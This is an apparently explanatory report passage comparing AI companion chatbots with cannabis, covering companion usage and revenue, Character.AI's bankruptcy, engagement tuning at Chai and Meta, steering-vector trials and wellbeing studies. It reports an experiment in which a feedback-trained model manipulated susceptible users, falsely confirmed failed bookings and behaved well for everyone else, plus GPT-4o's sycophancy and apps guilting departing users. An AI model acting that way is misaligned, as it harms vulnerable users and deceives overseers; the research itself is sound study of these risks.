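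Some of these customers have a diagnosable disorder. Burns and colleagues found that 14 percent of past-year users in 2011 met the criteria for cannabis abuse or dependence, the diagnoses then in use. That group accounted for 26 percent of days of use and 37 percent of purchases. People who did not meet the criteria still made most purchases, and the 37 percent is a share of purchases, not dollars spent. According to a Motherboard interview about the Davenport and Caulkins study, daily or near-daily users spent about $2,200 a year, the same as a pack-a-day smoker, and people who never attended college accounted for half of all days of use.

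### How unevenly people use companions

The best information on the use of AI companions comes from Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, said the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, but that usage "varies widely" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

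An average of two hours could mean that everyone chats for two hours, or that one user in ten chats for eleven hours and the rest for one. Adams gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to the truth.

The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives an earlier average of 80 minutes a day for 20 million monthly users, compared with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. The later average of 120 minutes is higher, but if both averages cover all monthly users, total time fell from 1.6 billion minutes a day to 1.44 billion. The average could have risen because light users left, even if those who stayed spent no more time chatting. Character.ai also removed under-18s from open-ended chat between the two counts, and Adams did not make clear whether the 120 minutes came before or after that.

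Cannabis researchers relied on people's own reports of how many days they had used, because nobody else had a record. Companion companies log every message, and they could report the shares of time and revenue that come from the top tenth of users. A regulator would need both numbers to test premise 2 for a given product.

### Subscriptions, credits and advertising

A dispensary earns something on every gram, so even its heaviest users are profitable. A companion company pays for computing each time its model generates a reply, and whether it earns anything in return depends on what it charges for.

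Suppose a companion has 100 users. Twenty heavy users each send 3,000 messages a month, and 80 light users each send 100. Each message costs the company a tenth of a cent. Under a subscription model, a quarter of the heavy users and 5 percent of the light users pay $10 a month, and the rest use the product free. Under an advertising model, all users have free access, and advertisers pay $2 for every 1,000 messages.

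| Monthly totals (hypothetical) | 20 heavy users | 80 light users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 60,000 | 8,000 |
| Computing cost | $60 | $8 |
| Subscription revenue | $50 | $40 |
| Surplus with subscriptions | −$10 | $32 |
| Advertising revenue | $120 | $16 |
| Surplus with advertising | $60 | $8 |

If the company sells subscriptions, it would be better off if its heavy users left, but if it sells advertising, the same users with the same habits supply 88 percent of its surplus. For premise 2, this is the main difference between companions and cannabis. A companion company's interest in heavy use depends on how it is paid, and it can change that within months.

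The subscription result depends on computing costs, though. Heavy users in this example are five times as likely to pay, so a company might hope that drawing a light user into heavy use would persuade them to subscribe. Turning one light user into a heavy user would add an expected $2.00 in subscriptions and $2.90 in computing costs, a loss of 90 cents. It would make money if a message cost less than about 0.07 cents. Computing costs have tended to fall, so a flat fee protects heavy users only while their messages stay expensive. A subscription company also has a steady interest in keeping users attached enough to renew, even if it would prefer them to send fewer messages.

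When a company sells paid credits, such as packs of messages, or charges for extra images or a longer memory, its revenue clearly grows with use, as a dispensary's does. The slot machines that Courtwright describes also took money on every spin. Credits may be the worst model for people who struggle to stop, because the company earns the most from them.

A small, committed audience can bring in a lot of revenue. Juro Osawa reports in the technology publication The Information that Wrtn Technologies of Seoul has two AI storytelling apps for devoted fans of anime and games in South Korea and Japan. The company says the apps bring in more than $8 million a month from fewer than 500,000 monthly users, or about $17 each. This revenue figure doesn't show how much Wrtn spends on computing.

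General assistants have mostly relied on subscriptions, but advertising is becoming another source of revenue. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, but not on its more expensive plans. It also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see on its other services. Meta can therefore cover the cost of a long chatbot conversation without placing advertisements in it. Advertisements within the conversation would also raise problems of persuasion.

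A person who confides in a free assistant every night used to only cost its maker money, but advertising makes that person a source of revenue. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent is voluntary and against its financial interest, and advertising makes it more expensive to keep.

While it lasts, investor funding can also give a company reason to increase engagement whether or not its heavy users cover their costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, notes that Character.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023 after raising $150 million. According to Rijo, its subscriptions brought in only about $0.6 million a month in January 2024, so investors had valued the company at well over 100 times a year's subscription revenue. They were presumably paying for an audience and its growth. A cannabis shop has no equivalent, since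 nobody funds it to give the product away for years.

### Whether heavy use paid at Character.AI

Character.AI had very high engagement for a consumer app, but it lost money throughout. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's reporting of the Adams declaration. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) gives $56.1 million for January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. The company cut these costs by renting cheaper processors and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own.

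Revenue never caught up with costs. It peaked at $5.3 million a month in August 2026, when the company was still losing $8 to 9 million a month. Even if every month from January to August had matched that peak, revenue would have totalled $42.4 million, well short of the computing bill alone. Staff cost another $19.7 million.

The August revenue consisted of $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The standard subscription cost $9.99 a month in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. At that price, $2.8 million implies about 280,000 subscribers, or a little over 2 percent of monthly users. This is considerably lower than the 9 percent of users who pay in the hypothetical company above.

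Advertising was the part of revenue that grew with use. Character.AI introduced it in mid-2025, and monthly revenue from it rose fivefold in 13 months. It then brought in roughly 35 cents for every dollar of computing, compared with two dollars in the hypothetical example, if August's computing bill was close to the 2026 average. On those figures, an extra hour of free chat lost money even with advertisements, though it may have cost less than the average implies because some computing costs do not rise with each message. Computing costs had halved since 2024 and advertising was growing quickly, so the company was moving towards making a profit on heavy use, but it ran out of money first.

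Character.AI earned about 44 cents a month per user, compared with $17 for Wrtn. Character.AI's huge, young audience mostly did not pay, while Wrtn's small audience does. Character.AI was not profitable despite two hours of daily use, because it lacked an effective way to charge for it.

The bankruptcy is imperfect evidence about the business model, because the company was also in legal trouble. Families had sued over harm to children, including a user's suicide, and regulators were investigating. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributed its position to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Rijo, the lawsuits and regulators frightened off the investors who had kept the service running. But Koebler reports that the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without the legal costs, and the computing bill alone supports this.

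One failure does not mean that the market is unprofitable. PYMNTS puts mobile revenue from AI companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier. Koebler, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic can raise more cash, and that Meta and Google can subsidise AI with advertising income. If dedicated companions struggle to cover their costs, more companion use may move to general assistants whose makers can afford to run them at a loss.

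### The auction

A Delaware bankruptcy court supervised the sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the first bid for the app and its user data was $10 million, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November 2026. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge insisted on disclosure.

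Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Cash made up $24.7 million of the bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a further $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court still has to approve both sales, and will hold hearings on December 7 and 8.

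The winning bid equals about six months of revenue at the August rate and about 3 percent of the 2023 valuation. It covers the brand, apps, models and accounts together, so it does not put a separate price on the data, but it does suggest an upper limit. Forty-two state attorneys general, who oppose the sale, count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The company has excluded minors' accounts from the transfer. Even if the buyer values only the remaining accounts, the bid comes to less than $2 for each.

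The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says user information will move with the platform so that people keep their characters and chat histories. In *The Ticker Tape*, Andelka Phillips, a legal scholar at the University of Leicester, compares the case with the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe and thinks the possible resale of such intimate records shows the need for reform. Data gives a seller another reason to want heavy users, since people who talk for hours disclose more, but judging by this auction, it is a minor reason compared with subscriptions and advertising.

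The new owner will inherit the problem that ruined the old one. At August's rate, the business would lose as much as its purchase price in about four months. Smirks and Pangs can cut costs further, sell more subscriptions, charge for more features or show more advertisements. Cheaper computing would lower the cost of each hour of chat, and credits or advertisements would make each hour bring in revenue. Any of these changes could make the company more dependent on its heaviest users than it was when investors were funding it.

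## What makes a product stronger

Premise 3 is that sellers can make the product stronger. Legal sellers have quickly raised the THC content of cannabis. Companies can also tune a chatbot so that people use it more, and two companies have published their methods. It is less clear that a chatbot has anything like potency, a single property that a seller can raise and a regulator can measure.

### Stronger cannabis

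The strength of legal cannabis is easy to track in Ontario because a single wholesaler, the Ontario Cannabis Store, supplies every licensed shop and lists a THC range for each product online. *An update on cannabis products, cannabinoid content, plant type, and prices* (Antwi, Matheson and colleagues, 2026) compared the listings from early 2022 and early 2024. On average, the top of the range for dried flower rose from 24.7 to 29.4 percent, an increase of nearly a fifth, and the bottom rose from 19.0 to 23.1 percent. By 2024, 97 percent of the store's dried flower had at least 20 percent THC, the level it describes as "very strong".

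Concentrates are much stronger than dried flower. In 2024, hash averaged 44 percent THC, a brittle extract called shatter 67 percent, resin 80 percent, and vaporiser cartridges 82 percent. The store listed 224 kinds of cartridge and 373 kinds of dried flower. In Washington State, most extracts exceed 60 percent THC, and inhalable extracts have more than doubled their market share since legalisation, according to research that Antwi and colleagues cite.

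The price of a gram of dried flower fell 15 percent, from about CA$9.30 in 2022 to CA$7.91 in 2024. The amount of THC in each gram rose over the same period, so the price of a milligram of THC fell by about 29 percent, from 4.3 cents to 3.0 (using the midpoint of each range). The price of THC in vaporiser cartridges fell even faster, but at 4.6 cents a milligram it still cost more than THC in flower. People who buy cartridges are presumably paying for convenience or a more intense effect.

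These figures cover listings, not sales, so each product counts once however many packets it sells. Still, a wholesaler has little reason to stock strong cannabis that nobody buys.

A grower whose flower is listed with several hundred others on one website needs a way to stand out, and THC content is the obvious one. The names indica and sativa, which sellers use to promise a relaxing or an energising effect, are mainly marketing terms. One study cited by Antwi and colleagues found that THC content alone predicted how strongly people felt a product's effects, after allowing for its other characteristics, so it is sensible for a customer who wants a strong effect to compare THC figures. Heavy users, who buy most of the cannabis, add to the demand because they build up tolerance and need more THC to feel the same effect.

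Legal shops also compete with illegal sellers. In another study, about a third of Canadian consumers were likely to buy edibles illegally, attracted by THC levels that legal shops can't offer. Canadian law allows at most 10 milligrams of THC in a package of edibles, and the average chocolate on the Ontario website contained that much.

### Whether people take less of a stronger product

The American cannabis industry has opposed limits on THC by arguing that people titrate, meaning they take less of a stronger product to get the same effect. If they titrated fully, stronger flower would deliver the same dose of THC with less smoke, which would be better for their lungs. In *Do Cannabis Users Reduce Their THC Dosages When Using More Potent Cannabis Products?* (2021), Leung, Stjepanović and colleagues reviewed the 15 studies they could find up to June 2020 and concluded that some people can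 titrate, but there is less evidence that regular users do.

In laboratory experiments from the 1970s to the 1990s, volunteers often took smaller or shorter puffs of stronger cannabis but generally still absorbed more THC. The cannabis in these experiments contained less than 4 percent THC, so the results are a weak guide to modern products. In a later experiment, 19 people inhaled as much as they liked for ten minutes from a vaporiser containing cannabis with either 2.9 or 6.7 percent THC. With the stronger cannabis, ten of them reached similar or lower peak levels of THC in the blood, and the other nine reached higher levels.

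In another experiment, which used legal products, people who usually took concentrates reached more than twice the blood THC of people who smoked flower, but did not report feeling more intoxicated. They may have built up tolerance. If so, how intoxicated people feel is a poor guide to how much THC they have taken, and people rely on that feeling to titrate their dose.

The most useful estimate comes from 98 young Dutch smokers who used their own cannabis while a device measured their puffs. Those whose cannabis was about four times as strong inhaled about half as much smoke, which would give them roughly twice the THC, so the dose rose with the square root of the strength. If smokers in Ontario compensated to the same degree, the 19 percent rise in the strength of flower would have raised their dose by about 9 percent. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates from one small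 sample, but it illustrates partial titration, in which smokers offset some of the added strength by inhaling less.

Averages may also hide the users of most concern. In a survey of users in San Francisco and Amsterdam, about two-thirds said they used less when their cannabis was stronger. But researchers who interviewed customers of Dutch coffee shops, which sell cannabis openly, found a younger group with more symptoms of dependence who said they inhaled stronger cannabis more deeply. Leung and colleagues found no studies of whether people eat less when edibles are stronger. Adjusting the dose is probably harder with edibles, because the effects take time to appear and people may eat more while they wait.

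### How a company tunes a chatbot for engagement

A language model can write many different replies to the same message. To find the ones that keep people talking or bring them back, a company picks a signal it can record automatically, such as session length, a return visit the next day or a thumbs-up. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict that signal from the conversation so far and a possible next reply. The chatbot can draft several replies and show the user only the one the reward model scores highest, or the company can retrain the chatbot to write replies that score well. Either way, the company then compares the new version with the old one in a live test on users.

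*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai provided an early example of filtering replies for engagement. The researchers labelled a reply as engaging if the user carried on talking after it. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and a filter based on these labels picked the one most likely to be engaging. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer than with the same chatbot without the filter.

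The team also ran a 30-day comparison of three reward models, each trained to predict something different:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back a month later. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Those with the longest conversations started fewer of them, and those who started the most had shorter ones. So a company that wants more engagement has to choose between longer conversations and more frequent use, and a limit on one may not affect the other.

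Drafting 16 replies instead of four made Chai's conversations about 14 percent longer but quadrupled the computing needed for each message, so the company kept to four. Computing costs, which also made Character.AI's heavy users expensive, limit how far a company will go to increase engagement.

Meta has published a much larger and more recent example. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta used their choices to train its main reward model, which scores replies. Other models predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta trained the characters' model on replies that scored well, then used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that its replies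 earn higher scores.

Meta gave each new version of the model to a random group of users for seven days. It measured breadth, the average share of days on which people used the characters, and depth, the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the one before, by as much as 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Since each version started from the last, the gains accumulated. Like Character.AI's two hours a day, both measures are averages, so they can't show how much of the use came from the heaviest users.

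The twelfth version was an exception. Meta's reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's about 71 percent of the time, an unusually high figure, but depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth hardly changed. Tuning had produced replies that scored well with the reward model but did not appeal more to users, partly by filling them with emojis. Meta now treats any preference rate above 65 percent as a warning. Tuning also weakened other abilities. The last version before launch scored 50.5 percent on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68 percent for the model Meta had started from.

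An essay on the forum LessWrong, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that live comparisons alone have probably done little to shape chatbots so far, because each update yields only one yes-or-no result and a model can't learn much from that. This is a fair point about companies that use live tests only to approve finished versions, but Chai and Meta went much further by using reward models to score very large numbers of individual replies.

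### When users reward the wrong replies

People do not always give a thumbs-up to the reply that is best for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. They trained a small model that initially behaved almost entirely safely, using several rounds of ratings from users simulated by language models. Some of these users wanted approval for something harmful, some wanted help with a booking, some wanted advice, and some talked about politics.

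Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage harmful plans when the user would reward it for it. It also told users that bookings had gone through when they had failed. When the researchers made only 2 percent of users susceptible to this kind of influence, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Safety training and a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the problem.

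The experiment shows what such training can produce but doesn't measure how often it does so. The researchers wrote background descriptions suggesting that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent, and they acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent real ones in every setting. Real people give less obvious clues, although a companion has far more information about someone after months of conversation. According to Live Science's *'Meth is what makes you able to do your job'*, Carroll told The Washington Post that he had seen the commercial incentives but had not expected major companies to act on them so soon.

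OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users in April 2025. After an update, GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

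OpenAI's automated tests of its GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, researchers' term for flattery and excessive agreement, and it released the update because of the users' reaction. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

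OpenAI then said that it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat personality problems in a model as a reason to block a launch, even if users liked the new version. It also said that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI could keep its January 2026 promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and still repeat the mistake of the April update, which went wrong because of ratings.

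### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Chai and Meta could show that their tuning worked without knowing exactly which qualities of the replies made people stay. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead changed one quality, relationship-seeking, by known amounts and measured how people responded. This is the closest thing yet to a dose experiment on AI companionship.

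They used a steering vector. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the model's numbers as the model writes, in order to shift its replies in a chosen direction. If the numbers at one layer are *h* and the vector is *v*, the steered model continues from *h* + λ*v*, where λ is the dose.

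To find the vector, the team assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a reserved reply to the same message. They then searched for the list of numbers that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. They applied it to Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta. With λ at 0, the model behaves as Meta released it. At +1, it jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own and takes a personal interest in the user. At −1, it is formal and impersonal.

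The researchers could have instructed the model how friendly to be, but users can often talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When they simulated users who asked the model to change its manner, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the census in age, gender and race. A third of them had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1). They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and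 91 percent of those who started finished. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the reserved ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100, but not more helpful. Liking peaked at a λ of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because people dislike a machine that pushes affection on them.

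The relationship-seeking versions were also 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People tired of them a little and warmed to the reserved versions by about as much.

Attachment followed a different course. Each week, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended. They also felt 10 points more understood and relied on the model slightly more. These effects also peaked at the moderate dose. Sadness at parting grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, but the feeling of being understood declined. At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, but on average the relationship-seeking versions did not produce more goodbyes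 than the reserved ones. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting, which psychologists also see in addiction. In their study, 23 percent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a reserved one, one more person fell into this group. The same was true for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version instead of politics with a reserved one. The classification is generous because it counts any rise in wanting alongside any fall in liking, however small. It also measures wanting with a single question about sadness. The result is better evidence of an early tendency than of dependence.

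The dose made no measurable difference to wellbeing. The team combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. The relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and their effect on social health was also close to zero. People's mood improved slightly more after each conversation with a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit faded too.

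The subject of conversation mattered more than the dose. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers think this was probably a missed benefit, not a direct harm. People who discussed politics for a month did better than those who had only one session, while people who discussed personal matters for a month did about the same as those who had only one. But the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

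Commercial models are already close to the dose with the largest effects. In the study, another AI model rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and scores for relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28 in the experiment. If companies follow what users prefer, they have reason to raise the dose a little, but not all the way to +1.

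### Where the comparison with potency breaks down

Kirk and colleagues point out that a higher dose of a drug typically produces more dependence, whereas their highest dose of relationship-seeking produced less attachment than a moderate one. A legal maximum that restrained only the most relationship-seeking companions would therefore have little effect, since people like those less anyway. It would need to restrain the moderate ones that companies have most reason to sell.

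AI companions also have no standard unit of strength like the milligram of THC. λ describes one vector applied to one layer of one model, and +0.5 would mean something else in ChatGPT. Regulators could instead use ratings of replies, as the comparison of 100 models did, but those ratings depend on the judge and the test messages. Raising λ also increased sycophancy in the team's tests, from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5, so users may be responding partly to agreement as well as friendliness.

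Relationship-seeking is only one way to increase use. When Meta let users ask its characters for pictures, breadth rose by 1.7 percent, and a version that also sent pictures unprompted raised it by a further 2.1 percent. Some companion apps send manipulative messages to users who are trying to leave, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A company that had to make its chatbot less affectionate could use methods like these instead.

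People titrate cannabis by smoking less of it when it gets stronger, though not by enough to offset the added strength. By contrast, they use a chatbot tuned for engagement more as it gets stronger, because that is what the company designed it to do. Users of an ordinary chatbot can dilute it by asking it to be less friendly, as the simulated requests showed, but those who enjoy its affection have little reason to ask.

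The trial of steering vectors could not show how much people would choose to use each version, because the researchers paid participants and fixed the length of their conversations. Chai and Meta measured use but did not isolate the effect of relationship-seeking. So there is good evidence that companies can increase use, and separate evidence that a moderate amount of relationship-seeking increases attachment. A trial that let people talk for as long as they liked to versions with different amounts of relationship-seeking could test whether the amounts that increase attachment also increase use.

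A companion's strength also depends on who is using it. Although people differ in their tolerance for THC, a cannabis product is the same for every buyer, whereas a companion can respond differently to different users. The model that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful replies to susceptible users and ordinary ones to everyone else, so an inspector posing as a typical customer could have found nothing wrong with it.

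Memory was one possible chatbot equivalent of THC, since a user's history with a chatbot might be expected to make it stronger. In the trial, participants noticed when the model remembered them, and this made them see it as slightly more of a friend, but no more likeable or engaging. The trial covered only four weeks of short conversations, and someone who has confided in the same companion for a year may respond differently.

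Strength is also hard to measure in a short test. Meta's tests lasted seven days. In the British trial, the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement had fallen only from 11 points to about nine and a half after the first week. A company that stopped there would have overestimated how much people would like them after a month and missed most of the rise in sadness at parting, which came in the fourth week.

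## Dependence, harm and benefit

Premise 4 is that heavy use harms some people. For cannabis, psychiatrists have a diagnosis that lets them count those people, though the counts vary widely. There is no such diagnosis for the use of AI companions, and randomised trials have found only small average effects, some good and some bad. The trials lasted weeks, and few of their participants used a chatbot heavily.

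### Cannabis use disorder

People who depend on a drug lose control of how much they use, suffer withdrawal when they stop, or carry on despite harm. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, builds on these signs in listing 11 symptoms of cannabis use disorder, including using more than intended, failing to cut down, craving, giving up other activities, and withdrawal. Someone has the disorder if they show at least two symptoms within a year and their use causes significant impairment or distress. Two or three symptoms make it mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe.

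Across pooled studies of 23,518 people who used cannabis regularly, 47 percent had withdrawal symptoms (Bahji, Stephenson and colleagues, 2020, *Prevalence of Cannabis Withdrawal Symptoms Among People With Regular or Dependent Use*). The rate was higher among daily users and patients in clinics.

The prevalence of the disorder depends heavily on whom researchers count. *Differentiation of Therapeutic and Illicit Drug Use via Metabolite Profiling* reports that 2.5 percent of American adults have it in a given year, as do up to a third of those who used cannabis in that year. It also estimates that 27 percent of people who use cannabis develop the disorder at some point. *Cannabis Use and Its Impact on Mental Health in Youth* describes a 2014 survey of 55,271 Americans in which 3.5 percent of people who had ever used cannabis met the criteria, compared with 11.6 percent of past-year users and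 15.3 percent of past-month users. Nearly the same people have the disorder in each group, so the rate rises mainly because the group gets smaller.

The criteria also affect estimates of dependence. The 2014 survey used the manual's previous edition, which did not count craving or cannabis withdrawal. *Cannabis use and dependence among festival attendees* cites a review in which estimates ranged from 3.5 to 40.9 percent, with a pooled figure of 13 percent. It attributes such differences to the screening questionnaire, the country, the year and the strength of the cannabis.

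In the 2014 survey, 22 percent of heavy users had the disorder, compared with 16 percent of moderate users and 10 percent of light users. This supports premise 4 for cannabis, but most heavy users did not have the disorder and some light users did.

No psychiatric manual has an equivalent diagnosis for AI companions. DSM-5 recognises one behavioural addiction, gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization also recognises gaming disorder. Chatbot researchers often measure "emotional dependence", meaning distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. This resembles withdrawal but leaves out loss of control. Computer scientists have also done little research on the subject. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found only two papers on addiction at the leading AI conferences, which published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone.

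### Whether heavy use causes distress

Heavy users of cannabis and of chatbots tend to be unhappier than other people. Heavy use may make people unhappy, unhappy people may use more for relief, or both may happen and make each other worse. Something else, such as a divorce, may also cause both the heavy use and the unhappiness. In Australia, about 37 percent of people in mental health treatment had a problem with cannabis in the past year, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the prevalence of alcohol*, which is consistent with all of these explanations. The studies behind that figure ranged from 4 to 77 percent, partly because some counted diagnoses and others counted daily use.

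Heavy users can be unhappier than light users even if the product helps them. People who take more painkillers are in more pain on average, but the painkillers do not cause the pain.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict how connected they later felt. Whether chatbot use predicted feeling worse later therefore depended on the measure. In PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

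*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start usually still did at the end, and those who used them more intensively at the end spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, with indirect effects of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all at once, so it can't show which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by then.

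Another study compared Reddit posts by Replika users with posts by similar people who did not use it. Replika users wrote more about relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. HIIT calls this causal evidence, but 18 users interviewed for the same project said they often turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully account for events like these if they happened around the time someone downloaded the app.

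### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Random assignment removes this problem, but only for the variables that researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the 11 researchers, including Pataranutaporn, worked at the MIT Media Lab, and the other four worked at OpenAI.

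The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation: any subject the person liked, a set personal topic each day, or a set impersonal one. This made nine groups. A personal prompt might ask what people were most grateful for, and an impersonal one how historical events had shaped modern technology.

The table gives the main regression coefficients. The first three columns show how a group differed from its comparison group at the end, and the last shows how outcomes changed as people spent more time with the chatbot each day.

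| Outcome | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open topics | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale 1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Time with other people (scale 0–5) | not significant | not significant | not significant | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

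The claim that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely comes from the last column, which shows only a correlation. Participants had to talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day but could choose to talk for longer, and lonelier people may have chosen to talk more.

The other three columns are closer to a true experiment, but the researchers adjusted them for how long people talked each day, which the assigned mode had changed. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can bring back the bias that random assignment removes. The effects are also very small. A shift of 0.03 on a four-point scale is too little for anyone to notice.

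The clearest randomised result is that people assigned to the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40 percent more than the 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. This supports premise 3, that sellers can make the product stronger, more than premise 4.

Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with others. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it caused either change. They note that holidays or the season might have done so.

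The trial also included almost no heavy chatbot users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of 28, whereas Character.AI reported an average of two hours. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. People who had used companion apps before the trial scored higher on dependence at the end, but almost three-quarters of participants had never used one.

### Trials with and without a chatbot

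Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones.

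After one and two weeks, Replika users said more often that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to, but the difference had disappeared by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the earlier difference as a greater desire to connect with other people, though it could also mean that the chatbot left users wanting more of its company.

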